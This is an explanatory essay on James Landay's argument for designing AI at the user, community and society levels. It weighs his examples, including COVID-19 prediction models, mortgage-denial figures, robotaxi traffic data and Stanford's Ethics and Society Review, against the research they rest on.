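# James Landay's Three Levels of Human-Centered AI Design: User, Community and Society

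## Why Landay says good intentions are not enough

James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University, argues that whether an AI system does good depends on how its makers design it, not just on whether they chose a worthy use for it, such as medicine or education. He says they should consider the system's users, the people around those users whom it also affects, and society as a whole from the start. He calls AI designed this way human-centered, and he has made the case for it mainly in talks, slides and interviews.

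### Landay's background and terms

Landay works in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them. Stanford HAI's *James Landay* (2024), a profile by the institute he now directs, traces his interest to high school, when his father, an attorney and early computer user, kept asking him for help. For his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, he built SILK, a program that let designers sketch a screen layout on an electronic tablet and then operate the sketched buttons and scroll bars. Research had found that people became less inventive when they designed on a computer, and Landay wanted them to think about the big idea before the fonts and colors. At Berkeley he made DENIM, a similar tool for websites. Many of his later systems used machine learning, for instance to tell from sensor data whether someone was running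 or cycling. In the McKinsey podcast interview *The case for human-centered AI*, he said that he does not create algorithms himself but has used AI in perhaps 75 to 80 percent of the systems he has built.

Landay's tools came out of user-centered design, a process that starts from the needs of the people who will use a system and repeatedly tests versions with them. The designer of a hospital program might watch nurses at work, give them a rough version to try, note where they make mistakes, and revise it.

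Two older terms, "participatory design" and "indirect stakeholder", also recur in Landay's scheme. In participatory design, the people a system affects help make design decisions, rather than only providing information through surveys or observation studies. The approach goes back to Scandinavian workplace projects of the 1970s. An indirect stakeholder is anyone a system affects who does not use it, such as the patient of a doctor who uses AI. Batya Friedman and her colleagues were using that term by the early 2000s in value sensitive design, a method for taking human values into account when building technology. Landay lists value sensitive design as related work in his January 2023 slides, *"AI for Good" Isn't Good Enough*.

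Landay co-founded the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which opened in 2019. He became its co-director in 2024 and has been its sole director since 2026. He insisted on having "human-centered" in the institute's name, then noticed that people used the term to mean quite different things. At first he thought this might be useful, but he later decided that HAI needed an agreed meaning. The Stanford HAI profile describes two researchers whose work doesn't fit his definition. One is an AI researcher who picks health as a topic without considering the effects on doctors, patients and society. The other is a sociologist who studies an algorithm's effects on workers only after an employer has installed it.

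### The argument

"AI for Good" is a label for projects that apply AI to socially valuable areas. Landay does not object to the choice of areas. In the November 2025 version of his slides, *"AI for Good" Isn't Good Enough*, prepared for a Stanford class, he begins with harms that technology has already done, among them manipulation through social networks, addictive games and biased criminal sentencing. He then tells the students that recognizing such effects is not enough. When experts apply AI to an important area, the AI often fails, or it works but solves the wrong problem. A system can also work as intended and still harm people its makers never considered.

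So Landay wants to change the design process as well as the goal. In his slides, he describes this as a change in "who we study" when looking for problems, developing solutions and evaluating the finished system. A team that talks only to users at each of these stages will tend to find only users' problems. He also told McKinsey that many faults cost much less to fix early in the process than after release.

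Landay states his conclusion modestly. In the slides he promises a "better chance" of a positive impact, and in the interview he said that a technology-centered team is "less likely to succeed" in doing the good it set out to do. Hardly anyone would dispute that good aims do not guarantee good results, but his claim that systems go wrong because their makers studied or involved too few people needs evidence.

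### The COVID-19 models

Landay's main example is the rush to build prediction models for COVID-19. The Stanford Daily reported that he told an HAI conference in November 2022 that AI experts had created hundreds of models in 2020 to diagnose the disease or predict a patient's risk. The newspaper cited a review led by Laure Wynants, an epidemiologist at Maastricht University, which found that none of 232 algorithms was viable for clinical use, though two showed promise.

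The numbers are right but need some qualification. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues updated their review, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (2020), several times, and the version with the figure of 232 covers 169 studies. They rated 226 of the models at high risk of bias and the other six as unclear, so the accuracy the developers reported was probably too high. They could not yet recommend any of the models for widespread use in clinical practice, which is a little milder than "none viable". The 232 include 24 retests of existing models, and the methods ranged from simple scoring rules to deep learning, so they were not 232 separate AI systems. One of the two promising models, the 4C Mortality Score, works by adding up points.

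"None" was also no longer true by 2022. In their final update that year, Wynants and colleagues reviewed 606 models (again counting retests) that predict who will fall ill or how a patient will fare, and found 29, about one in twenty, at low risk of bias. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020), a second team, which included Derek Driggs of the University of Cambridge, reviewed 61 studies of machine learning on chest X-rays and CT scans. All 61 had passed a quality screen, but the team found no model of potential clinical use.

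The people who built these models meant well and still failed, which supports Landay's premise. Whether the episode supports his remedy depends on why they failed. Wynants and Driggs described the causes in interviews for MIT Technology Review's *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid* (2021). Many teams had unknowingly used chest scans of children who did not have COVID-19 as their examples of non-COVID cases, so their models learned to identify children rather than the disease. Driggs's own group trained a model on scans of people who were either standing up or lying down. Because the sicker patients were more often lying down, the model learned to predict severe illness from posture. Other models learned to rely on the font that a hospital with many serious cases used to label its scans. Some teams combined data from several sources without noticing duplicates, so they tested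 their models on patients already in the training data.

A radiologist on the team might well have noticed the problems with the children's scans and the patients' posture. Landay's approach would also have helped make clear where and for whom each model was intended. Wynants and colleagues could not identify the intended care setting for 75 of the 232 models, or the intended patients for 27. A developer who had started from a particular doctor's decision would have had to settle both. Driggs thought that working more closely with clinicians and sharing models so that others could test them would together solve "maybe 50%" of the problems his team had found, but he gave no separate figure for working with clinicians.

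Many of the other problems were statistical. Wynants and colleagues rated 218 of the 232 models, or 94 percent, at high risk of bias in the analysis. Twenty-nine models had adequate data and study design and fell short only in their analysis. In the final update, the most common fault was too small a sample, which affected 67 percent of the models, followed by poor evaluation of the model's performance, at 56 percent. A model trained on too few patients tends to learn their peculiarities and then does badly on new ones. Talking to users or communities doesn't fix this problem, which requires more data and a competent statistician.

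The COVID-19 record therefore supports part of what Landay recommends: working with the intended users and building teams that mix medical and technical expertise. It offers little support for consulting a wider community or forecasting effects on society, since neither review traced the failures to the lack of such work. It gives some support to his complaint about wrong problems, because the reviewers dropped diagnostic models from their update as less relevant once tests became widely available after the summer of 2020, although few developers could have counted on that availability in March.

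Landay gave McKinsey an example that fits his diagnosis better. Companies released computer vision systems that could not recognize Black women. He said the faults were not very hard to fix, but the companies found them only after release, when critics publicly shamed them. In this case, earlier testing with a wider range of people would very probably have exposed the problem.

### The mortgage figures and the radiologists

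The Stanford Daily's account of the conference also illustrates algorithmic bias with figures on home loans, which it does not attribute to Landay. The newspaper reported that in 2019, US lenders were 80 percent more likely to deny Black applicants, and 70 percent more likely to deny Native American applicants, than similar White applicants.

The figures match those in Martinez (2021), *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data*, an investigation for the news outlet The Markup. Martinez analyzed about 2.4 million applications and held income, debt, loan size and other factors constant. The analysis used logistic regression, which compares odds rather than probabilities, so "80 percent more likely" slightly overstates the difference. If a White applicant has a 10 percent chance of denial, a similar Black applicant with 1.8 times the odds has a chance of about 17 percent,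 not 18.

A bigger difficulty is that the study measured lenders' decisions. Most lenders use automated underwriting software but can override it, and the public data omit what the software recommended, so nobody can tell from these figures how much of the gap an algorithm produced. The public data also omit credit scores, as the lending industry quickly objected. Martinez replied that the federal consumer finance regulator had found higher denial rates for people of color even with credit scores held constant.

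Three Federal Reserve economists, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, later had access to the confidential data. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2024), they report that lenders denied about 18 percent of Black applicants in 2018 and 2019, more than twice the rate for White applicants. After they accounted for credit scores, other risk factors and the software's recommendations, the denial rate was still 2 percentage points higher for Black applicants than for White applicants, and about 1 point higher for Hispanic and Asian applicants. They think risk factors missing from their data explain at least some of the remaining gaps.

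This weakens the mortgage figures as evidence of a biased algorithm, but they are still relevant to Landay's argument. The government underwriting systems that Bhutta and colleagues studied are not allowed to use race, yet they approve Black and Hispanic applicants at lower rates. These applicants have lower credit scores on average, and the economists trace such differences in part to past and present discrimination elsewhere, for example in the labor market. A system can treat identical applicants the same way and still pass on an old inequality, and a team that tests it only with loan officers is unlikely to ask about that. Neither study addressed whether asking would have changed any lending decision.

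Landay supports his charge that experts solve the wrong problem with an example from Curt Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist and AI researcher. Langlotz says "Will AI replace radiologists?" is the wrong question, and the right answer is "Radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't." The choice of question affects the design. A team that wants to replace radiologists will try to match their diagnoses and may do nothing more, while a team that expects radiologists to stay has to find out which parts of the job need help and how a doctor will notice when the software is wrong. Langlotz's answer is a prediction, though, and Landay gives no data for it in his slides. It also considers only the user and leaves out the patient, who is the indirect stakeholder here.

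### Why AI needs more than earlier software did

User-centered design worked well enough for word processors and websites, but Landay gives two reasons why AI needs something more. He told McKinsey that ordinary software is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output, while AI systems use probabilistic models and may give different results. That makes them harder to design and harder to guard against when they go wrong. The point fits chatbots better than the COVID-19 models, many of which would return the same score for the same scan. Their problem was that they followed a bad rule that nobody had written down. Both problems are reasons for more testing, which a team could do with users alone.

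Landay's other reason, which is his argument for considering people beyond the user, is that AI systems have "many more side effects than traditional computing systems". He said this in a talk described in *Reimagining AI design for a more human-centered future* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi. AI systems affect other people in the user's community, as a self-driving car affects pedestrians, and they affect entire societies. Older software had side effects too, so the difference is one of degree, and he did not try to measure it.

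### How Landay differs from Shneiderman

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who founded the Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory at the University of Maryland, also spoke at the 2022 conference. He too calls for human-centered AI, but he means something different by it than Landay does. In his essay for Issues in Science and Technology, *Human-Centered AI*, he recalls debating Pattie Maes of MIT in 1997. She favored software agents that take the initiative for their users, while he favored designs that let people understand and control what the software does. He still holds that view. He wants AI to supply "supertools" that amplify human ability, with visible controls and activity logs for investigating failures, and he wants people to remain responsible for the outcome.

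Shneiderman mainly asks whether a person controls the finished product, while Landay asks who took part when the team was deciding what to build. A diagnostic tool that leaves every decision to the doctor could pass Shneiderman's test but fail Landay's if its makers never spoke to a patient. A driverless shuttle that residents helped plan might satisfy Landay, but Shneiderman would still ask who could stop it. In practice, their approaches overlap a good deal. Shneiderman also relies on observing and testing with users, and Landay repeats in his slides one of HAI's founding principles, that AI should augment people and not replace them.

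### The idea from 2019 to 2026

HAI opened in 2019, before the three levels were developed. Speakers at the November 2022 conference were discussing what it means to center individuals, communities and society. Landay's slides from January 2023 already contain the whole argument, under the title he has used since. He gave the talk in London that April, and his abstract, *'AI For Good' Isn't Good Enough* (2023), states that AI development must be "user-centered, community-centered, and societally-centered". He repeated the talk at Stanford in February 2024, as recorded in Stanford HAI's *"AI For Good" Isn't Good Enough* (2024), and again in Abu Dhabi in May 2025 and to the Stanford class that November.

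Landay updated his examples over those years to include generative AI and software agents, but the core slides stayed almost word for word the same. He also continued to admit that the field was at an early stage. In November 2022 he said it was in "the early days of finding the right design processes", and in May 2025 he said "really early days". He restated his position in Forbes in January 2026, in a line quoted on Stanford HAI's *James Landay* page: "we need to move beyond just thinking about the user."

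## What designing at each of the three levels involves

Landay gives his most exact account of whom to study, how, and when in the abstract of his January 2023 talk. Designers study users' needs and abilities and test designs with them repeatedly. They involve communities in the early stages through participatory techniques. They forecast effects on society throughout the project and try to limit the harm.

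### The user level

The user level is ordinary user-centered design, in which designers understand the problem before they start building. In its introduction to a 2019 podcast interview with Landay, Stanford Engineering contrasted this approach with that of engineers who develop the coolest technology they can think of and then look for a use.

GPTCoach, an exercise-coaching chatbot from Landay's group, shows how early interviews can change a design. It is built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Landay co-wrote, describes the obvious approach as feeding the model a person's health data and having it give advice. The GPTCoach team first interviewed health experts and prospective users. The experts said that they avoid unsolicited advice and help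 clients work out their own goals and obstacles. So the team built the chatbot around motivational interviewing, a counseling technique that works this way, and judged it by how well it followed the technique. Trained experts who coded every transcript from a lab study found the chatbot's conversational moves consistent with the technique, or neutral, over 93 percent of the time, though it still fell short of skilled human coaches in important ways.

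This result concerns how GPTCoach talks and doesn't show that anyone exercised more. In a 2024 Stanford Engineering podcast, *The future of AI coaching*, Landay said he planned to test the coach for about three weeks to fix bugs, then for three to six months to see whether people keep to their goals better than they otherwise would. He also recalled an early study in Seattle in which one participant saw another walking up a hill and asked why she bothered, since walking on the flat earned the same credit. Landay concluded that group features, though popular, can backfire, and his team left them out of the coach's first version.

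### The community level

At the community level, Landay wants designers to include the people around the users in decisions early, while the team can still change its plans. He told McKinsey that a team might then find that "some of those people should be our users as well."

At HAI's 2022 conference, Jodi Forlizzi of Carnegie Mellon University described a casino that had replaced its bartenders with automated machines, according to Stanford HAI's *How Do We Design and Develop Human-Centered AI?* (2022). The cocktail servers complained that the machines were slow and made poor drinks, that they had to send in smaller orders to avoid contamination, and that they earned fewer tips. A manufacturer focused on satisfying the casino and its guests could easily overlook the servers, even though they sent in the orders. If its designers had treated the servers as users, they would have tested the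 ordering process with them on a busy night. Forlizzi's team, working with the hospitality union Unite Here, heard the complaints after the casino had made the change, whereas Landay wants designers to ask the people affected beforehand.

Researchers use the word "participatory" for quite different degrees of community influence. Ziems and colleagues describe participatory research as treating community members as equal collaborators, but one of their examples is based on interviews with reporters, editors and news executives. The interviews led to a design requirement for an open model that newsrooms could adapt to their own tasks, instead of a commercial product. But answering a researcher's questions doesn't give anyone a vote on the design, and Landay doesn't specify in his abstract how much say a community should have.

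Landay suggests that teams new to this approach start with the community level. MBZUAI reported that he told his Abu Dhabi audience that going beyond their direct users to the community would already give them a chance of a more positive impact.

### The society level

A system affects a whole society only if it becomes very widespread. In the McKinsey interview, Landay suggested that designers ask what negative impacts their system might have if it succeeds, and how they might mitigate them. Even a self-driving car that never makes a mistake can add to traffic. Engineers are more used to asking what happens if a system fails.

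At the societal level, a team can't interview everyone in a city, so it has to rely on experts and forecasts. Landay offers less guidance for this level than for the other two. In his February 2024 slides, he pairs each level with earlier work. For users, he lists guidelines for human-AI interaction by Saleema Amershi of Microsoft Research and her colleagues. For communities, he lists value sensitive design and *Design Justice*, Sasha Costanza-Chock's book on design led by marginalized communities. For society, he lists Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*, which examines how search engines reinforce racism. Noble's book can alert a team to kinds of harm it hadn't considered, but it critiques systems already in use and doesn't provide a forecasting method.

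### Self-driving cars at each level

In his November 2025 slides, Landay applies the three levels to self-driving cars, but he doesn't combine the levels with his three tasks of finding problems, developing solutions and evaluating systems. The table below combines them, and is an interpretation of his slides, not a scheme he has published.

| Task | User level: the driver | Community level: pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers | Society level: a city or region |
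|---|---|---|---|
| **Find problems** | Observe and interview drivers about their needs and abilities | Ask people who share the road when a car's behavior would confuse or endanger them | Ask transportation experts what happens to traffic if the cars succeed, and whether better public transit would serve the city more |
| **Develop solutions** | Try versions of the console with drivers and revise them | Let pedestrians and cyclists help decide how the car signals and gives way | Plan with the city to limit added traffic, for example by parking idle cars |
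| **Evaluate systems** | Test whether drivers understand the display and can take over safely | Count crashes and near misses, and ask people whether they feel safe crossing | Compare total miles driven, congestion and transit use before and after launch |

The three groups of people and the question about public transit come from Landay. The conference report adds the console, the need for the cars to work with cyclists and pedestrians from the start, and the consultation with transportation experts. The other entries, including the whole bottom row, are illustrations.

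Landay still labels the user "Driver", which suits a privately owned car, but the user of a robotaxi, or driverless taxi, is the passenger. Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the United States, has its own version of the three levels. In a talk published by the IIT Institute of Design, its head of user experience, Ryan Powell, discussed how design builds trust in self-driving cars among individuals, communities and cities. Powell wants cities to trust the cars, while Landay also wants designers to ask whether a city would be better off with something else.

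Crash rates are one possible measure at the community level, and Waymo does well on them. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study covering roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. An overall crash rate doesn't show how much pedestrians and cyclists benefit or how the cars affect traffic, but fewer crashes are good for nearly everyone on the road.

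### The Texas forecast

At the 2022 conference, Landay cited a Texas study that predicted self-driving cars would worsen congestion because more people would move farther from work and commute in. He asked whether society should put the money into public transportation instead if roads get more crowded and cities less livable.

Stanford HAI did not name the study, and it is uncertain which one it was. Two earlier pieces of work from the University of Texas at Austin resemble it. Mobility Lab's *Fully autonomous vehicles may make us safer, but could add to traffic* (2017) covers a talk by Kara Kockelman, a transportation researcher there, who expected the cars to worsen congestion. UT Austin's *Do Autonomous Driving Features Really Make Roads Safer?* (2022), published four months before the conference, describes a study in which owners of cars with features such as automatic braking reported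 driving more miles than similar people without them. However, that study compared cars already on the road and did not forecast where people would live.

Later research in Texas suggests that self-driving cars could have both benefits and drawbacks. In *Self-driving vehicles could widen access while adding traffic*, Nordqvist (2026) reports that a University of Texas at Arlington review combined 195 estimates from 26 articles and found an average increase of 5.95 percent in total miles driven. According to Streetsblog USA (2026), the increase would still exceed 5 percent if people switched to shared robotaxis, and one of the researchers, Stephen Mattingly, thinks that is enough to jam key intersections. In UT Arlington's *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag* (2026), the researchers also explain, as Landay did, that easier travel could encourage people to live farther from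 work.

A team led by Southern Methodist University reached a more hopeful conclusion for the Dallas-Fort Worth area. SMU's *Autonomous vehicles could potentially cut DFW congestion* describes 25 experiments with regional planners' traffic model, in which driverless cars made up 25, 50 or 100 percent of the total. The team also explored the effect of commuters living farther from work. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because more miles don't always mean more congestion. If automated cars can safely follow one another more closely than human drivers do, the same road can carry more of them. A forecast therefore depends a good deal on how much extra road capacity the modelers assume.

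### What the robotaxi data show

California requires robotaxi companies to report their mileage, so researchers can now check some of this against real trips. *Millions of Trips, 'Waymo' Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analyzes Waymo's reports for roughly its first 1,000 days of commercial service. The share of miles driven with a passenger rose to about 56 percent and then leveled off, according to *Autonomous vehicles were supposed to cut traffic*, an article about the study. The cars drove the remaining 44 percent empty, while waiting for a request or on the way to a pickup. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports little sign of improvement since. In September 2026, Waymo gave about 51,000 rides a day in the state, and nearly half its miles were empty.

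If a car carries passengers for 56 percent of its miles, a five-mile ride takes about nine miles of driving. Whether that adds to traffic depends on how the passenger would otherwise have traveled. A person driving the same route in their own car would cover five miles, plus any search for parking, and a bus passenger would add almost nothing. Ride-hailing cars with human drivers come closer to the nine miles. Streetsblog SF (2026) reported in June that they also travel almost half their miles without passengers.

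A report on New York was less favorable to robotaxis. Its analysts estimated that robotaxis would drive empty at a rate 14.8 percent higher than ride-hailing cars, Streetsblog SF (2026) reported in July. Replacing ride-hailing cars with robotaxis would therefore increase traffic. If 2,000 robotaxis were introduced and other taxi trips did not fall, the robotaxis would add 293,800 miles of driving a day, or about 147 miles per car. These figures are projections, and they reflect New York's shortage of parking. In California, robotaxis spend about 58 percent of their empty time parked.

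Evidence about total traffic is weaker. Streetsblog NYC (2026) reported that total miles driven in San Francisco have gone up, and that the city's latest congestion report names Waymo as a possible contributor. But according to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*, Waymo still provided only a fraction of the state's taxi trips in September 2025, at nearly five million passenger miles a month.

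The robotaxi data therefore confirm that empty cars are a problem, which Landay's summary of the forecast did not mention. The data can't yet confirm the problem he did mention, because they record trips and not where people choose to live. They also don't answer his question about transit, since none of these figures compares robotaxis with the same money spent on buses or trains.

Designers can help reduce the miles that robotaxis drive empty. Waymo's cars now spend an average of 18 minutes empty between trips, down from 28 in 2023, probably because a larger fleet has cars closer to the next passenger. A company could also arrange more parking for idle cars. But the choice between robotaxis and public transit is mostly up to governments, so a design team that reaches this question will need to raise it with them.

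### Amershi's case for human-centered metrics

Miles driven and crashes measure what happens to people, but AI developers more often measure the model itself. At the 2022 conference, Amershi said that developers usually ask what models can do, when they should ask "what can people do with these models?" She argued that they optimize for accuracy, which isn't the only thing people value.

Her example was a Palestinian man who posted "Good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. The site's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and the company apologized only after police had arrested and questioned him. An accuracy score counts that as one wrong sentence, the same as a clumsy translation of a restaurant review. A more human-centered metric might give extra weight to errors that could get someone hurt or arrested, and a team using it might send apparent threats to a human translator.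 The case shows that an average score can hide how serious an error is, though it doesn't prove that a different metric would have prevented the arrest.

Another speaker, Niloufar Salehi of the University of California, Berkeley, described a design that starts from the harm errors can cause. Many doctors use Google Translate with patients who speak another language, and a hospital study found that it mistranslated 8 percent of sentences and instructions. A doctor who doesn't know the language can't tell which ones are wrong. Salehi's team was building a tool around the most common emergency room instructions, which people can check in advance.

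Asking users for feedback doesn't fully solve the problem Amershi describes. The man in her story wrote the post, but Hebrew readers were the ones using the translation, so he was an indirect stakeholder. Feedback from individual users covers only the first of Landay's three levels, but *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023), which cites those levels, notes that human-centered evaluation of chatbots has come to rely on it.

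### Stakeholders and evaluation in the 2026 survey

The survey by Ziems and colleagues, which appeared in May 2026 and has more than 50 authors besides Landay, gives a fuller account of both the people involved and the ways to evaluate a system. It concerns large language models, and its authors name four groups of stakeholders:

- **Data workers** label examples, rank a model's answers, or look for harmful output. The group also includes people whose writing ends up in the training data, often without their knowledge.
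- **Model developers** choose the data, the training goals and the tests.
- **End users** interact with the model directly.
- **Indirect stakeholders** of a model that takes a doctor's clinical notes include not only the patient but also the family, the insurer and the hospital's administrators.

End users match Landay's user level, and indirect stakeholders roughly match his community level, although an insurer is hardly part of a doctor's immediate community. According to the survey, listing every indirect stakeholder can seem impossible, so designers should look for people who have little voice in the design, are most likely to suffer harm, or might benefit in unintended ways.

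Data workers and model developers have no obvious place in Landay's levels, which begin with the finished system's users and work outward. This is a gap because a team could study users, neighbors and the whole city without ever meeting the safety workers who may spend their days reading disturbing material so that users don't have to see it. The survey, however, does not include society among its stakeholder groups and covers it only under evaluation, which it also divides into three levels.

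Model-level evaluation tests what the model produces, often with exam-style questions. Ziems and colleagues warn that a model may have seen the questions during training, and that high scores may not carry over to real use. In one study of audio models, no single benchmark out of 20 strongly predicted how well the models did in live interaction. Ziems and colleagues favor tests that score a person and a model working together, which is close to what Amershi asked for. Landay has no equivalent of this level because he sorts people, while Ziems and colleagues sort the things a researcher can measure.

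Human-level evaluation concerns how people experience the system. The authors include helpfulness, empathy, user satisfaction, bias and safety. This level covers both users and some of the people Landay would put in the community, such as a job applicant who is rejected by a biased screening tool but has probably never used it. However, many of the safety tests the authors describe measure the model rather than anyone's experience, because they count how often it produces harmful text in response to hostile prompts.

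The survey's "societal-level" evaluation measures effects in the real world, which don't always match Landay's society level. One of its main examples is an experiment that compared the performance of students whose tutors had help from an AI assistant with that of students whose tutors did not. The tutors were the users and the students were the people around them, so Landay would call this the community level. Another example, a study of which US jobs language models are likely to affect, fits his society level much better.

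The two schemes also differ in timing. Landay wants forecasts from the start of a project, whereas most of the survey's societal methods need a working system with users. A team could use both by making a forecast early and checking it later, as researchers are now doing with robotaxis. The checks would have to run long enough, though. Ziems and colleagues call for longer studies because people tend to overrate a new tool at first, but the length they give for a long-term study is one week. That may be enough for the novelty to wear off, but it is far too short to find out whether commuters move farther from work.

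## Interdisciplinary teams and the projects that have tried the approach

Few people can do the work of all three levels, such as testing a car's display with drivers, running a workshop with cyclists and forecasting a city's traffic. According to MBZUAI, Landay told his Abu Dhabi audience that designing at all three levels is especially hard for people from technical fields, because they have had "no training to think about community or society." He therefore wants technologists and AI experts to work with designers, social scientists, humanists and experts in the field the system is for (such as doctors or teachers).

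### Why the experts should be there from the start

Many companies already have responsible AI groups or safety teams that look for harms. Landay told McKinsey that these teams are mainly engineers who check products before release. By then the company has a strong incentive to ship, and the teams "don't quite have the social capital to stop it." He would instead put much of that expertise in the product team from the start. An ethicist on that team can raise a problem while it is still easy to fix, and Landay expects colleagues to take a teammate more seriously than an outside reviewer.

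The point about cost is sound for any fault a team can find early. The point about social capital is less certain. Twenty engineers can still outvote one sociologist, and the sociologist may want the product released as much as they do. Landay gave no example of a team member who stopped a launch. His closest example was an ethicist with a background in political science who questioned how some language model researchers were releasing their software, but Landay didn't say whether the researchers changed anything.

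He illustrates the need for diverse teams with the computer vision systems that failed on Black women and other people of color. Some companies fixed the fault immediately after the public criticism, he said, while others fought the criticism. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021), a paper about a Stanford review of AI grant proposals, cites an audit that found a similar fault in software that guesses a person's gender. The software was less accurate for women and for people with darker skin, and especially inaccurate for women with darker skin.

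A more diverse team might well have noticed this sooner, if only because someone would have tried the software on their own face. But any team that tested widely and checked the results for dark-skinned women separately could also have found it, so the case supports broader testing at least as much as more diverse hiring. Another example in the same paper better supports Landay's call to include social scientists. A government could use perfectly unbiased face recognition to track down dissidents, and no accuracy test would reveal that danger.

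Landay admits that people from different fields often misunderstand one another. When he worked with an English professor and someone from the medical school, he found that they meant something different by "pilot study" than he did. He thinks such confusion sometimes leads to new ideas. Genevieve Bell of the Australian National University made a similar case at HAI's 2022 conference, calling for "productive discomfort," according to Stanford HAI. She left open how to teach people to work that way.

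### What workers know that designers miss

Everyone on Landay's list is an expert of some kind. Forlizzi would also include workers and managers, even though their views are likely to conflict. At the casino with the automated bartenders, for example, the cocktail servers knew that the machines were slow and were costing them tips, and a social scientist could have learned this only by asking them or watching them work.

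Forlizzi called many such systems "really hastily considered designs" and said that companies give even less thought to introducing them, training staff and studying the effects. The Stanford Daily reported her finding that hospitality tools, from drink-making robots to inventory software, had created more work and left employees less able to do the social and emotional work they wanted to do. Some of this damage depends on how employers introduce the machines, which designers may not control. Forlizzi didn't conclude that automation is always bad for workers, and she wants to compare minimal uses of it with more robust ones.

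Melissa Valentine, a Stanford management researcher, told the same conference about a Silicon Valley fashion company where technical staff and their colleagues did work closely together. She had embedded herself there as the company's buyers were starting to use an AI prediction tool. The buyers worked with the data scientists and came to treat the tool as a way to test their own theories. That is encouraging, but it is one company, and Stanford HAI's account doesn't cover whether the buyers made better decisions.

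### How HAI brings disciplines together

Landay told McKinsey that HAI's "sole" criterion for its internal research grants is whether a project brings together people from different schools or departments. He must be exaggerating, because Bernstein and colleagues also describe an ordinary merit review. The criterion is also easy to meet without including anyone who studies society, since a computer scientist and an electrical engineer come from different departments.

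Stanford has adopted "embedded ethics" for its students, an idea that Landay said it "unabashedly borrowed from Harvard." Teachers put ethics lessons into several computing courses instead of relying on one ethics course at the end of a degree. This addresses his complaint that engineers lack training, though he gave no evidence about whether students act differently afterward.

The Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which examines proposals for HAI grants, has published more evidence. It covers the long-range risks of applying a study's findings. Ordinary university ethics boards protect study participants, and under US rules they should not consider those long-range effects.

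Researchers submit a short statement with their grant proposal. The statement describes the project's main risks to society, to groups within it and to the world, and how they plan to reduce those risks. HAI chooses the proposals it wants to fund. A panel of faculty from fields such as anthropology, computer science, medicine and philosophy then reads them, and may point out new risks or suggest collaborators. HAI releases the money only when the process is complete.

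Bernstein and colleagues give the example of an AI system meant to keep students from dropping out. It might learn to focus on the students who are easiest to keep and neglect those most at risk. Researchers who foresee this can bring in an expert on inclusive education and test whether the system works for different groups.

In its first year, the ESR reviewed 41 proposals. The panel asked for at least one further round of discussion on all the large grants and 29 percent of the smaller seed grants. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, involving diverse stakeholders, possible misuse and whom the data represented. When the team surveyed researchers who had been through the process, 58 percent said it had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. They also wanted more guidance on how to think about such risks.

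These are good results for a new procedure, but they come from people who may well apply for HAI money again. They also measure the researchers' opinions of the process and don't show that any finished system did less harm.

The ESR also complicates part of Landay's argument, because its panel is a separate group of reviewers, the arrangement he distrusts in companies. However, the panel acts before the work begins and can delay funding, although HAI makes the final decision. The timing of a review and the reviewers' power may therefore matter as much as whether the team includes an ethicist.

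Zhao, Ziems and colleagues (2026) put more weight on formal responsibility in *Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a brief for industry that Landay co-wrote and HAI published in June. They advise companies to govern a language model jointly across their product, business, design, research, legal and risk teams. They want someone to be responsible for the whole process, from the evidence before launch to the decision to withdraw a system that no longer serves its users well. This would give a reviewer clearer authority than social capital does.

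But the teams Zhao and colleagues list are company departments, which may or may not employ a social scientist or a humanist. They tell companies to consider frontline workers and to involve stakeholders in pilots, but don't include those workers among the owners. Managers at the casino could follow this advice and still leave the servers without a vote.

### The smart-building project

The most detailed example in the November 2025 slides is research on smart buildings, which use sensors to learn about the people inside. The researchers began by testing whether an ordinary room affects people's well-being. *Physical workplaces and human well-being* (Douglas, Murnane and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment by 18 authors, including Landay, from fields such as civil engineering, psychology, education and computer science. Its pilots were an online survey of 304 people and 41 trial runs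 of the laboratory study.

The team prepared two similar offices at Stanford and covered the window in one with drywall. They furnished the rooms with either stained wood or white plastic laminate, and hung photographs of either a diverse group of people or only white men. This 2x2x2 design produced eight versions of the room, and each participant saw one. The team told participants that the study was about professional development, but more than a third guessed afterward that it was about stress. The paper analyzes data from 413 participants, one more than Landay gives in his slides.

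The main benefits concerned stress. After a stressful task, people's self-reported negative arousal, roughly how tense and upset they felt, rose by an average of 0.95 points in rooms with wood and 1.21 in rooms with plastic, and by 0.93 with a window and 1.23 without one. Wood also reduced a physical sign of stress that a wristband measured through the skin, but the window had no clear effect on it. None of the three features had a significant overall effect on belonging, creativity, environmental concern or donations to charity.

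Douglas and colleagues report the size of these effects as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in an outcome that a feature explains after the effects of the other features are removed. The significant effects on stress were 0.01 or 0.02, so each feature explained only about 1 or 2 percent of the variation. Earlier research on images of diverse groups had found values of 0.15 or more, and the team had planned for effects as small as 0.05.

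The main analysis made 33 comparisons (11 outcomes for each of three features), and three were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce one or two. But the three results match predictions the team registered in advance, which makes them more believable. Landay's slide heading, "Natural materials & windows decreased stress," is fair but doesn't show students how small the effects were.

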